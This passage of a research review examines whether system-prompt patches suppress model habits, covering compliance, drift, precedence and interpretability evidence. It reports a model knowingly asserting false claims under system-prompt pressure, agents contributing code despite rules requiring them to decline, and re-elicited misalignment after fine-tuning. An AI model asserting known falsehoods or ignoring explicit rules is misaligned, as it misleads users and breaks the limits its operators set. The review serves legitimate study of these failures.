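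The obvious remedy is to have fewer rules. The curves support it, but they come from lists of similar rules, and none of these experiments removed the unnecessary lines from a real product's prompt to see whether the remaining ones worked better. Other remedies have had modest results:

- In *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025), revising the answer after the model had written it raised the share of instructions followed by at most 7 percentage points with two instructions and 4 with ten.
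- Vasileva found that planning the answer first didn't help at all, while self-correction or choosing the best of five attempts let models handle one or two more rules.
- Eliav found no format that worked best for every model. Moving the rules from the system prompt to the user's message helped two models, hurt two and made no clear difference to the fifth.

Developers who use another language model to check compliance may also overestimate it. Kutomanov cites a test by Harada and colleagues in which 65.7% of answers were rated as following all ten instructions when a language model judged them, but only 21.3% when a program checked them.

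### Long conversations

Standing instructions can gradually weaken over a conversation, a problem called drift. One plausible explanation is that the system prompt stays in the text but makes up a shrinking share of it, so the rest of the text increasingly influences the answer. A 3,000-word prompt is nearly all of the text at the first message, but only a sixth of it after 15,000 words of conversation.

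*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024) introduced an early way to measure whether a chatbot keeps following its system prompt during a conversation. Two copies of the chatbot talk to each other under different system prompts. At a chosen turn, the researchers replace the next message with a probe question whose answer shows whether the chatbot still follows its prompt. They can repeat this at every turn without human judges, although a chatbot is a rather artificial conversation partner.

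*LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) studies conversations in which users reveal a task piece by piece, so a model can fail because it guessed the missing details too early. Corrective instructions in a system prompt are different because the model has the whole instruction from the start.

The newest long test that Kutomanov reviews is SEQUOR, from 2026, which uses constraints from real conversations and measures how well models follow them over 50 turns. With one constraint, accuracy fell by more than 11% between the first turn and the last. With several at once it fell by more than 38%, and with constraints introduced one after another it fell by more than 40%. A single corrective instruction may keep working fairly well in a long chat, but may not if the prompt contains many other rules. A judge model scored these answers, so the size of the drop is less certain than its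 direction.

Reminders are the best-tested remedy. An earlier test, MMMT-IF, spread requirements over a conversation of up to 20 turns. Repeating them all at the end of the input raised the share that models followed by an average of 22.3 percentage points. Kutomanov describes a 2026 experiment by Mittal in which repeating an instruction at the end of the prompt restored compliance to 90–100% in many cases. A reminder at the end also adds little computation, since it leaves the beginning of the text unchanged.

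The benefit of a reminder probably comes more from its position than from repetition. *Measuring What a Specification Determines* (2026) tested one rule at different places in a technical document that models had to turn into code. Moving the rule to a better position raised compliance from 23% to 42%, but stating it in both places did worse than stating it only in the better one. One of the two models accounted for the whole effect, so the evidence is weak, but it's enough reason for a developer to test a reminder before adding it.

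Reminders can also wear off. The corrections Luthra inserted into conversations about delusions worked for only a few turns. In SEQUOR, replacing a constraint halfway through restored accuracy to its initial level, but accuracy then fell faster than before. A product would need to repeat the reminder, perhaps at every turn.

### When the user wants something else

A corrective instruction can conflict with what the user asks for, as when the system prompt asks for plain prose and the user asks for a table. Models are supposed to have learned which instruction takes precedence, but *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li et al., 2025) found that six leading models did not apply this order consistently, even in simple conflicts about formatting. The models strongly favoured some kinds of constraint regardless of whether the system prompt or the user had asked for them.

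That bias can make a corrective instruction look effective when it isn't. If a model already tends to write prose, it will seem to follow a system prompt instruction to write prose over a user's request for a table. A fair test also has to swap the two instructions and check whether the model then produces a table.

Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, built tests from prompts that people had published in OpenAI's GPT Store and on HuggingChat. Fine-tuning on realistic examples of conflict improved the models considerably, and so did a method called classifier-free guidance. In its usual form, the software computes the probability of the next token twice, with the system prompt and without it, and exaggerates the difference:

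$$\log p_{\text{new}} = \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + \gamma \left[ \log p(y_t \mid s, x, y_{<t}) - \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \right] + c$$

The constant *c* makes the probabilities add up to 1, and γ = 1 gives the ordinary answer. Suppose a system prompt against compliments lowers the probability of "Great" from 10% to 5%. With γ = 2, the probability falls to about 2.5%. The method needs roughly twice the computation, and it strengthens every instruction in the prompt, including those that already have too strong an effect.

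Newer evidence is mixed. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are two configurations of one model released in September 2026, and Anthropic reports in their system card that the model is significantly less likely than its predecessors to ignore explicit constraints. The company ran about 4,100 simulated investigations per model. The measure covers constraints from users as well as developers, so it doesn't test precedence alone. In contrast, Tsuchida and colleagues cite a July 2026 study by Yang, He and Zhou of open-source projects that restrict AI-written contributions. When a project's rules required the agent to decline to contribute, all four models contributed every time, even with the exact rule in the prompt.

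Firmer wording is an easy remedy for some models. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) tested seven verbs in a regulation, running each version 25 times at each of four levels of enforcement. Grok complied in at least 92% of trials when the verb was "expects", but in as few as 8% when it was "recommends". That difference is reasonable, since a recommendation leaves the choice open. GPT-OSS complied in every trial.

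Developers don't always want a patch to override the user's request, though. The goblin ban makes an exception for requests that clearly call for a creature, and Anthropic's strict rule on lists allowed them when a user asked. Such exceptions prevent needless conflict, but they also make the instruction conditional, and Tsuchida and colleagues found that models have more trouble following conditional instructions. The condition they tested triggered the rule instead of suspending it, so it is still unclear whether "unless the user asks" weakens a patch.

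### Rules that do too much

A corrective instruction can suppress something useful even when the model follows it. Under the physics chatbot's principle, replies sound the same after right and wrong answers, so they contain no praise or feedback. Its developers wanted this, but in an ordinary tutoring product the same instruction would defeat much of the purpose.

Overreach can also lower the quality of the work. In Mittal's experiment, as Kutomanov reports it, adding a requirement about the form of the answer cut one model's accuracy on school-level arithmetic problems from 93% to 27%. A developer who checked only the format would have counted the instruction as a success. Eliav found that when Gemini Flash had to write an essay under 40 or more rules, presented as prose or a table, it often returned a fragment of text in which it seemed to be checking the rules instead of an essay.

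Models can also overdo positive instructions. The career chatbot had instructions to summarise occasionally, but it restated or summarised what people had said in 84% of its turns. Its activities also required participants to settle on a goal, an obstacle and a plan. The version without a chatbot used a survey that requested each decision once, whereas the chatbot repeated the request when people hesitated. Participants who received the most demands to decide reported the most doubt about their careers afterwards. The demands didn't necessarily cause the doubt, since hesitant people may have attracted more of them. The prompt did include instructions to restrain flattery, but the chatbot's flattery showed no link to any outcome.

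The researchers recommend limiting the number of such demands and accepting it when someone declines to choose. They haven't tested this on new participants.

Substitution is harder to document. Breunig suspects that a rule against bullet points produced dense paragraphs, but this remains untested. The usual tests would miss a substitute because they count only the forbidden behaviour. A developer would also have to count likely substitutes, such as gnomes, imps and other whimsical comparisons for the goblin ban, or compliments in the second sentence for a ban on opening praise.

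Narrower wording is the natural remedy for both problems. Testing it means scoring ordinary requests as well as the ones that provoke the fault, just as a test of sycophancy needs both valid and invalid pushback.

### The cost of obedience

Training a model to follow its system prompt more reliably would fix several of these failures, but the model would probably follow more of the bad instructions too. Grok's replies about South Africa, for example, came from following an unauthorised line in its system prompt.

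In its September system card, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 was honest less often than the Claude models released since Mythos Preview on 904 prompts from the MASK test. MASK first establishes what a model believes about a claim, then pressures it through the user's message or the system prompt and checks whether it contradicts that belief. Anthropic attributes the decline to system prompts that steer the model towards false claims, such as that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids. In its written reasoning, the model recognises that the claim is false but goes along with it, partly because it considers the request "low-harm".

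That judgement is sometimes reasonable. A developer may be building a game with a character who believes aliens built the pyramids, and a model that refused to play the part would be annoying. But a user who can't see the system prompt may not know it's a game.

The same system card also reports improvements that developers would want. Mythos 5.1 ignored fewer explicit constraints, it was less sycophantic in the simulated investigations, and the safety instructions in the Claude app's system prompt improved its handling of harmful requests. Anthropic doesn't claim that the greater obedience and the lower honesty have a common cause, and separate parts of the training could have produced them. But a developer who saw only that the model was more obedient would have no reason to check whether it was less honest.

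One remedy is to train the model to refuse certain instructions whoever gives them, as OpenAI does with the Root rules in its Model Spec. This works for instructions to help build a bomb, where the line is fairly clear. It's much harder for a false claim about the moon landing, because the same sentence can be a lie in one product and fictional dialogue in another. A developer can at least test for the problem by adding a few bad instructions to the prompt, such as one to assert something false to a user who sincerely asks, and measuring how often the model follows both the bad instructions and the good ones.

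## Whether the tendency remains under the instruction

A line in the system prompt that makes a habit rarer could work in one of three ways. It could remove the tendency for that conversation, so the model computes its answer much as a model without the habit would. It could leave the tendency in place but counter it with a stronger push the other way. Or it could block only the expression, so the habit still shapes most of the computation but the last layers keep it out of the text.

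A patch leaves the weights unchanged under all three descriptions, so we can't use that fact to tell which one is right. Ordinary software has the same ambiguity. Turning off a program's welcome message in its settings doesn't change the code, but the program may then either skip the routine that writes the message or run it and discard the result.

In their pure forms, the three descriptions lead to different predictions.

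| What the line does | Activations with the line in place | Conversations that strongly invite the habit |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the tendency | Resemble those of a model without the habit | The habit stays as rare as in such a model |
| Outweighs it | Show a push towards the habit and a stronger opposing one | The habit gradually returns |
| Blocks its expression | Differ from the unpatched ones only in late layers | Substitutes and related content appear |

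The old letter-counting instruction doesn't fit the table because it gave the model a procedure rather than opposing a habit. The model might therefore miscount just as badly as before whenever it skipped the steps.

### A prompt as a temporary change of weights

A prompt can have exactly the same effect on a model's computation as a change to its weights, as Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved for a simplified transformer block. Such a block has an attention layer, which brings in information from the other tokens, followed by a small network that starts by multiplying its input by a weight matrix *W*. Let *a* be the attention layer's output for one token when the corrective line is missing, and *a* + δ its output when the line is present. The block gives the same result without the line if one adds this to *W*:

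$$\Delta W = \frac{(W\delta)\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a \rVert^2}$$

Here $a^{\top}$ is *a* written as a row, and $\lVert a \rVert^2$ is the sum of its squared entries. Multiplying the new matrix by *a* shows why it works:

$$(W + \Delta W)\,a = Wa + W\delta\,\frac{a^{\top}a}{\lVert a \rVert^2} = W(a + \delta)$$

As an invented example, let *W* be the 2 × 2 identity matrix, *a* = (2, 0) and δ = (0, 1). Then ΔW has a single non-zero entry, 0.5 in the lower left corner. The changed matrix, *W* + ΔW, turns (2, 0) into (2, 1), which is what the network would have received with the line in place.

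The change has rank 1, meaning it is one column multiplied by one row, like the smallest possible LoRA correction. Of all the changes that give the network the same input, it has the smallest sum of squared entries. The theorem requires that *a* is not zero and that the network begins with an ordinary matrix multiplication. The simple version leaves out skip connections, which add a layer's input back to its output, but an extended version covers stacks of blocks that have them. In a test on a ten-layer model trained on linear regression, the two computations differed by about one part in a million.

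Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, extended the result to the designs behind Gemma, Llama and other current models. They removed the prompt from a small Gemma 3 model, recalculated its weights before every token, and got the same tokens that the original model produced with the prompt. At the lower numerical precision common in practice, the match fell to 87.5%, but a more stable version of the formula restored it to 100%. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, independently extended the original result to other token positions, later blocks and layer normalisation.

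Unchanged weights don't prove that the habit is still at work, because the equivalence means that the patched conversation runs exactly as it would on a model with different weights. But the theorem doesn't show that the habit is gone, either. It holds for any text in the prompt, including a line about the weather or a ban that fails, so a suitable ΔW exists whichever of the three descriptions is true. Goldwaser and colleagues caution that the equivalence doesn't mean that a transformer actually computes its answers this way.

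The change also depends on the token, since *a* and δ do. A retrained model uses the same weights for every token, whereas matching a prompt's effect would take different weights for each one. Context distillation, which trains a prompt's effect into the weights, is therefore usually an approximation. Dherin and colleagues fitted one fixed change to as many as 100 queries in a single-layer model. As they used more queries, the error on new queries came closer to the error on those used for fitting.

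### Adding and subtracting log-odds

A second formal account describes the model's behaviour instead of its weights. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat examples in the prompt and activation steering as two ways of moving the same quantity, the log-odds of a behaviour. If the behaviour has probability *p*, its log-odds are the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). Their model, with some symbols renamed, is

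$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b + \lambda m + \gamma N^{k}$$

where *b* is the starting value, *m* the strength of the steering and *N* the number of examples in the prompt. The constants λ and γ set how much each method contributes, and *k* is below 1, so each further example adds less than the one before.

The main tests of the formula used Llama 3.1 8B and five personas that post-training normally suppresses, such as a psychopathic one and one that believes life has no meaning. The model saw up to 128 example exchanges in which the assistant answered in character, then answered yes-or-no questions about whether it would say a given statement. The formula was fitted to the results at some steering strengths and used to predict the results at others. The predictions correlated with the actual results at 0.98, averaged over the five personas. The formula also predicted how many examples it takes before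 the model adopts the persona, with a correlation of 0.97.

The fit is very good, but it has limits. The additive pattern did not hold when the steering was too strong, and in one other model, phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect. A correlation over the whole range from 0 to 1 is also weak evidence about rates near zero, which matter most for a patch that works. Bigelow and colleagues also tested examples that elicit a behaviour, not instructions that forbid one.

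If a corrective instruction does work the same way, it subtracts a fixed amount from the log-odds. Take an invented habit that appears in 5% of answers, and a patch that lowers its log-odds by 3:

$$\ln\frac{0.05}{0.95} - 3 \approx -5.94 \qquad\qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{5.94}} \approx 0.26\%$$

In ten million answers, the habit would still appear about 26,000 times. A developer who checked 300 answers would have a 46% chance of seeing none of them and might conclude that the habit was gone. The same patch would be much less effective in conversations that invite the habit. It would reduce a rate of 50% to 4.7%, and a rate of 95% to 48.6%.

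The one large set of measurements on bans doesn't fit a constant shift well. By the curve that Rana fitted to bans on single words, a word with a probability of 10% without the ban still appears in about 6% of answers with it, which is a drop of 0.5 in log-odds. At 50% the drop is 1.6, and at 90% it is 2.7. So the ban pushed harder where the word was likelier, at least in that small model. (Part of this could come from averaging over questions that react differently.)

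*Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) steered a model along personality traits while it chose between fixed answers to a questionnaire. Steering changed the model's choices, but it had no effect when the system prompt described a character. This is another difficulty for the additive account, though the account could still hold if the description had already pushed the log-odds so far that a further shift no longer changed the chosen answer. Checking this would require looking at the probabilities of the answers as well as the model's choices.

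A single shift is also too simple to describe how a prompt changes a model's activations. In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) gave six open models the same texts or images under two different prompts, such as one asking about a story's topic and one asking about its emotion. They looked for a map from the first set of activations to the second. Moving every point by the same vector, or rotating and resizing the whole set, explained much of the change, but they needed a map that also mixes dimensions to nearly recover the arrangement under the second prompt. Such a map can move one message's activations further than another's, which a patch would need to do to change flattering answers and leave plain ones alone. However, their prompts switched tasks and did not correct a habit.

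### The model's state before the answer

If a line in the system prompt changes the tendency itself, the difference should be visible before the model writes anything. Researchers can look for it with a persona vector, a direction in the activations that corresponds to a trait such as sycophancy. They record the activations at the last token of the prompt and measure how far these lie along that direction. *Persona Vectors* (Chen et al., 2025) introduced the idea. According to *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (Kwon, Mammeri et al., 2026), the earlier paper showed that activations at this token can predict how strongly a prompt will bring out a trait.

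Kwon and colleagues studied the reverse of a patch, in which a trait is rare by default and some prompts bring it back. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on bad medical, financial and other advice, with the inoculation prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every example. The 7-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 1.2% of the time with an empty system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the training prompt. Some of that increase may come from the models simply following an instruction to be malicious, but less direct prompts, such as requests for unusual tips, also raised the rate.

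The researchers then compared the model's state under each test prompt with its average state on the training examples. The closer the two were, the more often the trait returned, with rank correlations of 0.89 in the smaller model and 0.77 in the larger. Similarity between the wording of the prompts correlated less strongly, at 0.67 and 0.51. For a second habit, writing in capitals, similarity of state correlated at 0.90 or more, while similarity of wording was useless for predicting it.

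The model's state before the first word of its answer predicts fairly well whether a suppressed trait will return. This is some evidence against the idea that prompts act only on the last step before the model produces a word. But this is a correlation, and nobody has yet reported the same measurement for the corrective lines in a product's system prompt.

*From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) provides stronger evidence by intervening on a model's activations. It changed them along a direction obtained from prompts, at every position in the prompt. On 300 questions, this closed 54.5% of the gap between the more and less sycophantic conditions. Changing activations along another direction while the model wrote its answer closed 21.0%, and doing both closed 74.9%. The two interventions also differed in layer and method, so the comparison doesn't prove that the prompt stage matters more. It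 does show that a change made while the model processes the prompt can remove much of the sycophancy, but not whether an ordinary sentence against flattery makes a similar change.

### What a ban leaves active

Several studies have looked at what happens inside a model that complies with a ban. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B tasks such as describing an arctic environment, with or without the instruction not to mention white bears. They used probes, simple classifiers trained to detect a concept in the model's activations. The model complied with the ban, but the probes still detected the concept of a white bear. The probes' scores were highest when the prompt asked for the bear, lower when it banned the bear, and much lower when it didn't mention the bear.

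The ban contains the words "white bear", and a probe that averages over the whole text will detect them, so this result may not be evidence of blocked expression. At the last token, where the effect of those words is less direct, the ban raised the probe's score by at most 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the increase faded in deeper layers. The researchers got similar results with bans that described the concept without naming it, but a description such as a large white arctic mammal still refers to the bear, and the probe could be detecting that.

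A probe shows that the model represents a subject, not that it is about to mention it. The goblin ban probably makes information about goblins easier to find in the activations, even though the answers mention goblins less. For the three descriptions, it matters more whether the subject still influences the answer. Ramnauth and Scassellati found that answers written under a ban were slightly closer in meaning to the banned concept than answers written without any mention of it. For example, a model told not to mention self-harm often wrote about crisis planning and psychiatric care. The average difference was tiny, at 0.012 on their similarity measure.

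*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which Claude models wrote an unrelated sentence after being told to think, or not to think, about a word such as "aquariums". In most of them, the internal representation of the word was more active than normal even when they were told not to think about it. In Claude Opus 4.1, this activity faded to its normal level by the final layer, while in the Claude 3 models it did not. The fading was more likely caused by the task of writing about something else than by the prohibition, because it also occurred when Opus 4.1 was told to think about the word.

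Rana's experiment is closer to an actual ban, and it changes the activations instead of only reading them. Rana ran the model with the ban but replaced the activations in some layers with those recorded without it. When the ban had worked, replacing the activations in layers 20 to 27 raised the forbidden word's probability by as much as 0.38. When it had failed, the same replacement lowered the probability by up to 0.15, which means the ban itself had made the word more likely. Replacing the activations in early layers had no effect. The ban therefore seems to take effect late, which fits the tendency being outweighed or blocked better than it being removed. However, later layers may be able to retrieve the instruction again after its early effects are erased, so the result doesn't prove that the early layers don't process it.

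Outweighing and blocking are hard to separate at the last step. A model gives each possible token a score, and the log-odds between a forbidden word *h* and an alternative *g* are just the difference between their scores:

$$\ln\frac{p_h}{p_g} = z_h - z_g$$

Lowering the score of "goblin" by 3 has the same effect on the ratio of the two words' probabilities as raising the score of "bug" by 3, so the answer looks the same either way. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) looked inside models to see which of these happens when a prompt negates something, and found both, but mostly the second. The middle layers promoted tokens that fit the negated meaning, and they also suppressed tokens related to the named word in only somewhat more than 30% of the examples. This supports the common advice to say what the model should do instead, since the model may not have to find an alternative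 if the prompt names one.

### Told to stop or trained to stop

None of the studies here compares a model told to suppress a trait with the same model after training against it, but work on fine-tuning gives some reason to doubt that training removes a habit cleanly. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) reports that models trained to stop using some of their learned rules did so quickly, while their internal representations changed much more slowly. The slow change continued at the same pace even in a version that stopped training against a token once it was already very unlikely. A recently retrained model may therefore still contain much of the old habit, as one corrected through the system prompt does.

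When a correction is made through training instead of the system prompt, the equivalent of deleting the line is more training. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) describes a test that gives models an unwanted behaviour, trains it out by several methods, and then trains them again, either on the data that caused the behaviour or on ordinary reasoning problems. If the behaviour comes back during the reasoning training, the first correction had mostly hidden it.

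Context distillation would make the missing comparison fairly easy with an open model. A researcher could give one copy of the model a system prompt line against flattery, train that line's effect into the weights of another copy, choose versions that flatter equally rarely, and compare their activations on the same messages. If both copies' activations had moved equally far from the direction associated with flattery before the answer began, it would be hard to claim that the prompt only hides a tendency that training removes.

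### Removing the line

The simplest behavioural test is to delete the line and see whether the habit returns. OpenAI's command makes this possible for the goblin ban. The test can confirm that the line is a patch, but it can't distinguish between the three descriptions, because under all of them the habit would return to its old rate in a new conversation.

A good test also replaces the instruction with an unrelated one, to check whether any extra instruction would have the same effect. When Ramnauth and Scassellati did this, the model mentioned the concept in 10.0% of answers with no ban, 12.3% with a ban on something else, and none with a ban on the concept itself, so the effect came from the ban's content. However, if they used each of their 136 contexts once per condition, a true rate of up to about 2% could still have produced no mentions.

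Deleting the line in the middle of a conversation is a different test, because the earlier answers stay in the text. After ten answers without a compliment, the model has ten examples of plain answers, and the additive account predicts that the habit will return at a lower rate than before the line was added. A developer who wants to know the model's underlying tendency should start a new conversation.

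A better way to learn what the line does is to leave it in place and send messages that make the habit more likely. The researcher would need messages that produce the habit in, say, 5%, 50% and 95% of answers without the line, and a comparison model that doesn't have the habit. If the rates with the line climb steeply across these messages, as in the invented example, the line is outweighing the tendency. If they stay close to the comparison model's rates, the line is better described as removing the tendency. If "goblin" stays rare while gnomes and imps become more common, the line is mostly blocking a word. The test doesn't require access to activations, so outsiders could run it on a commercial model through the API, though they would need thousands of answers per condition to measure the low rates.
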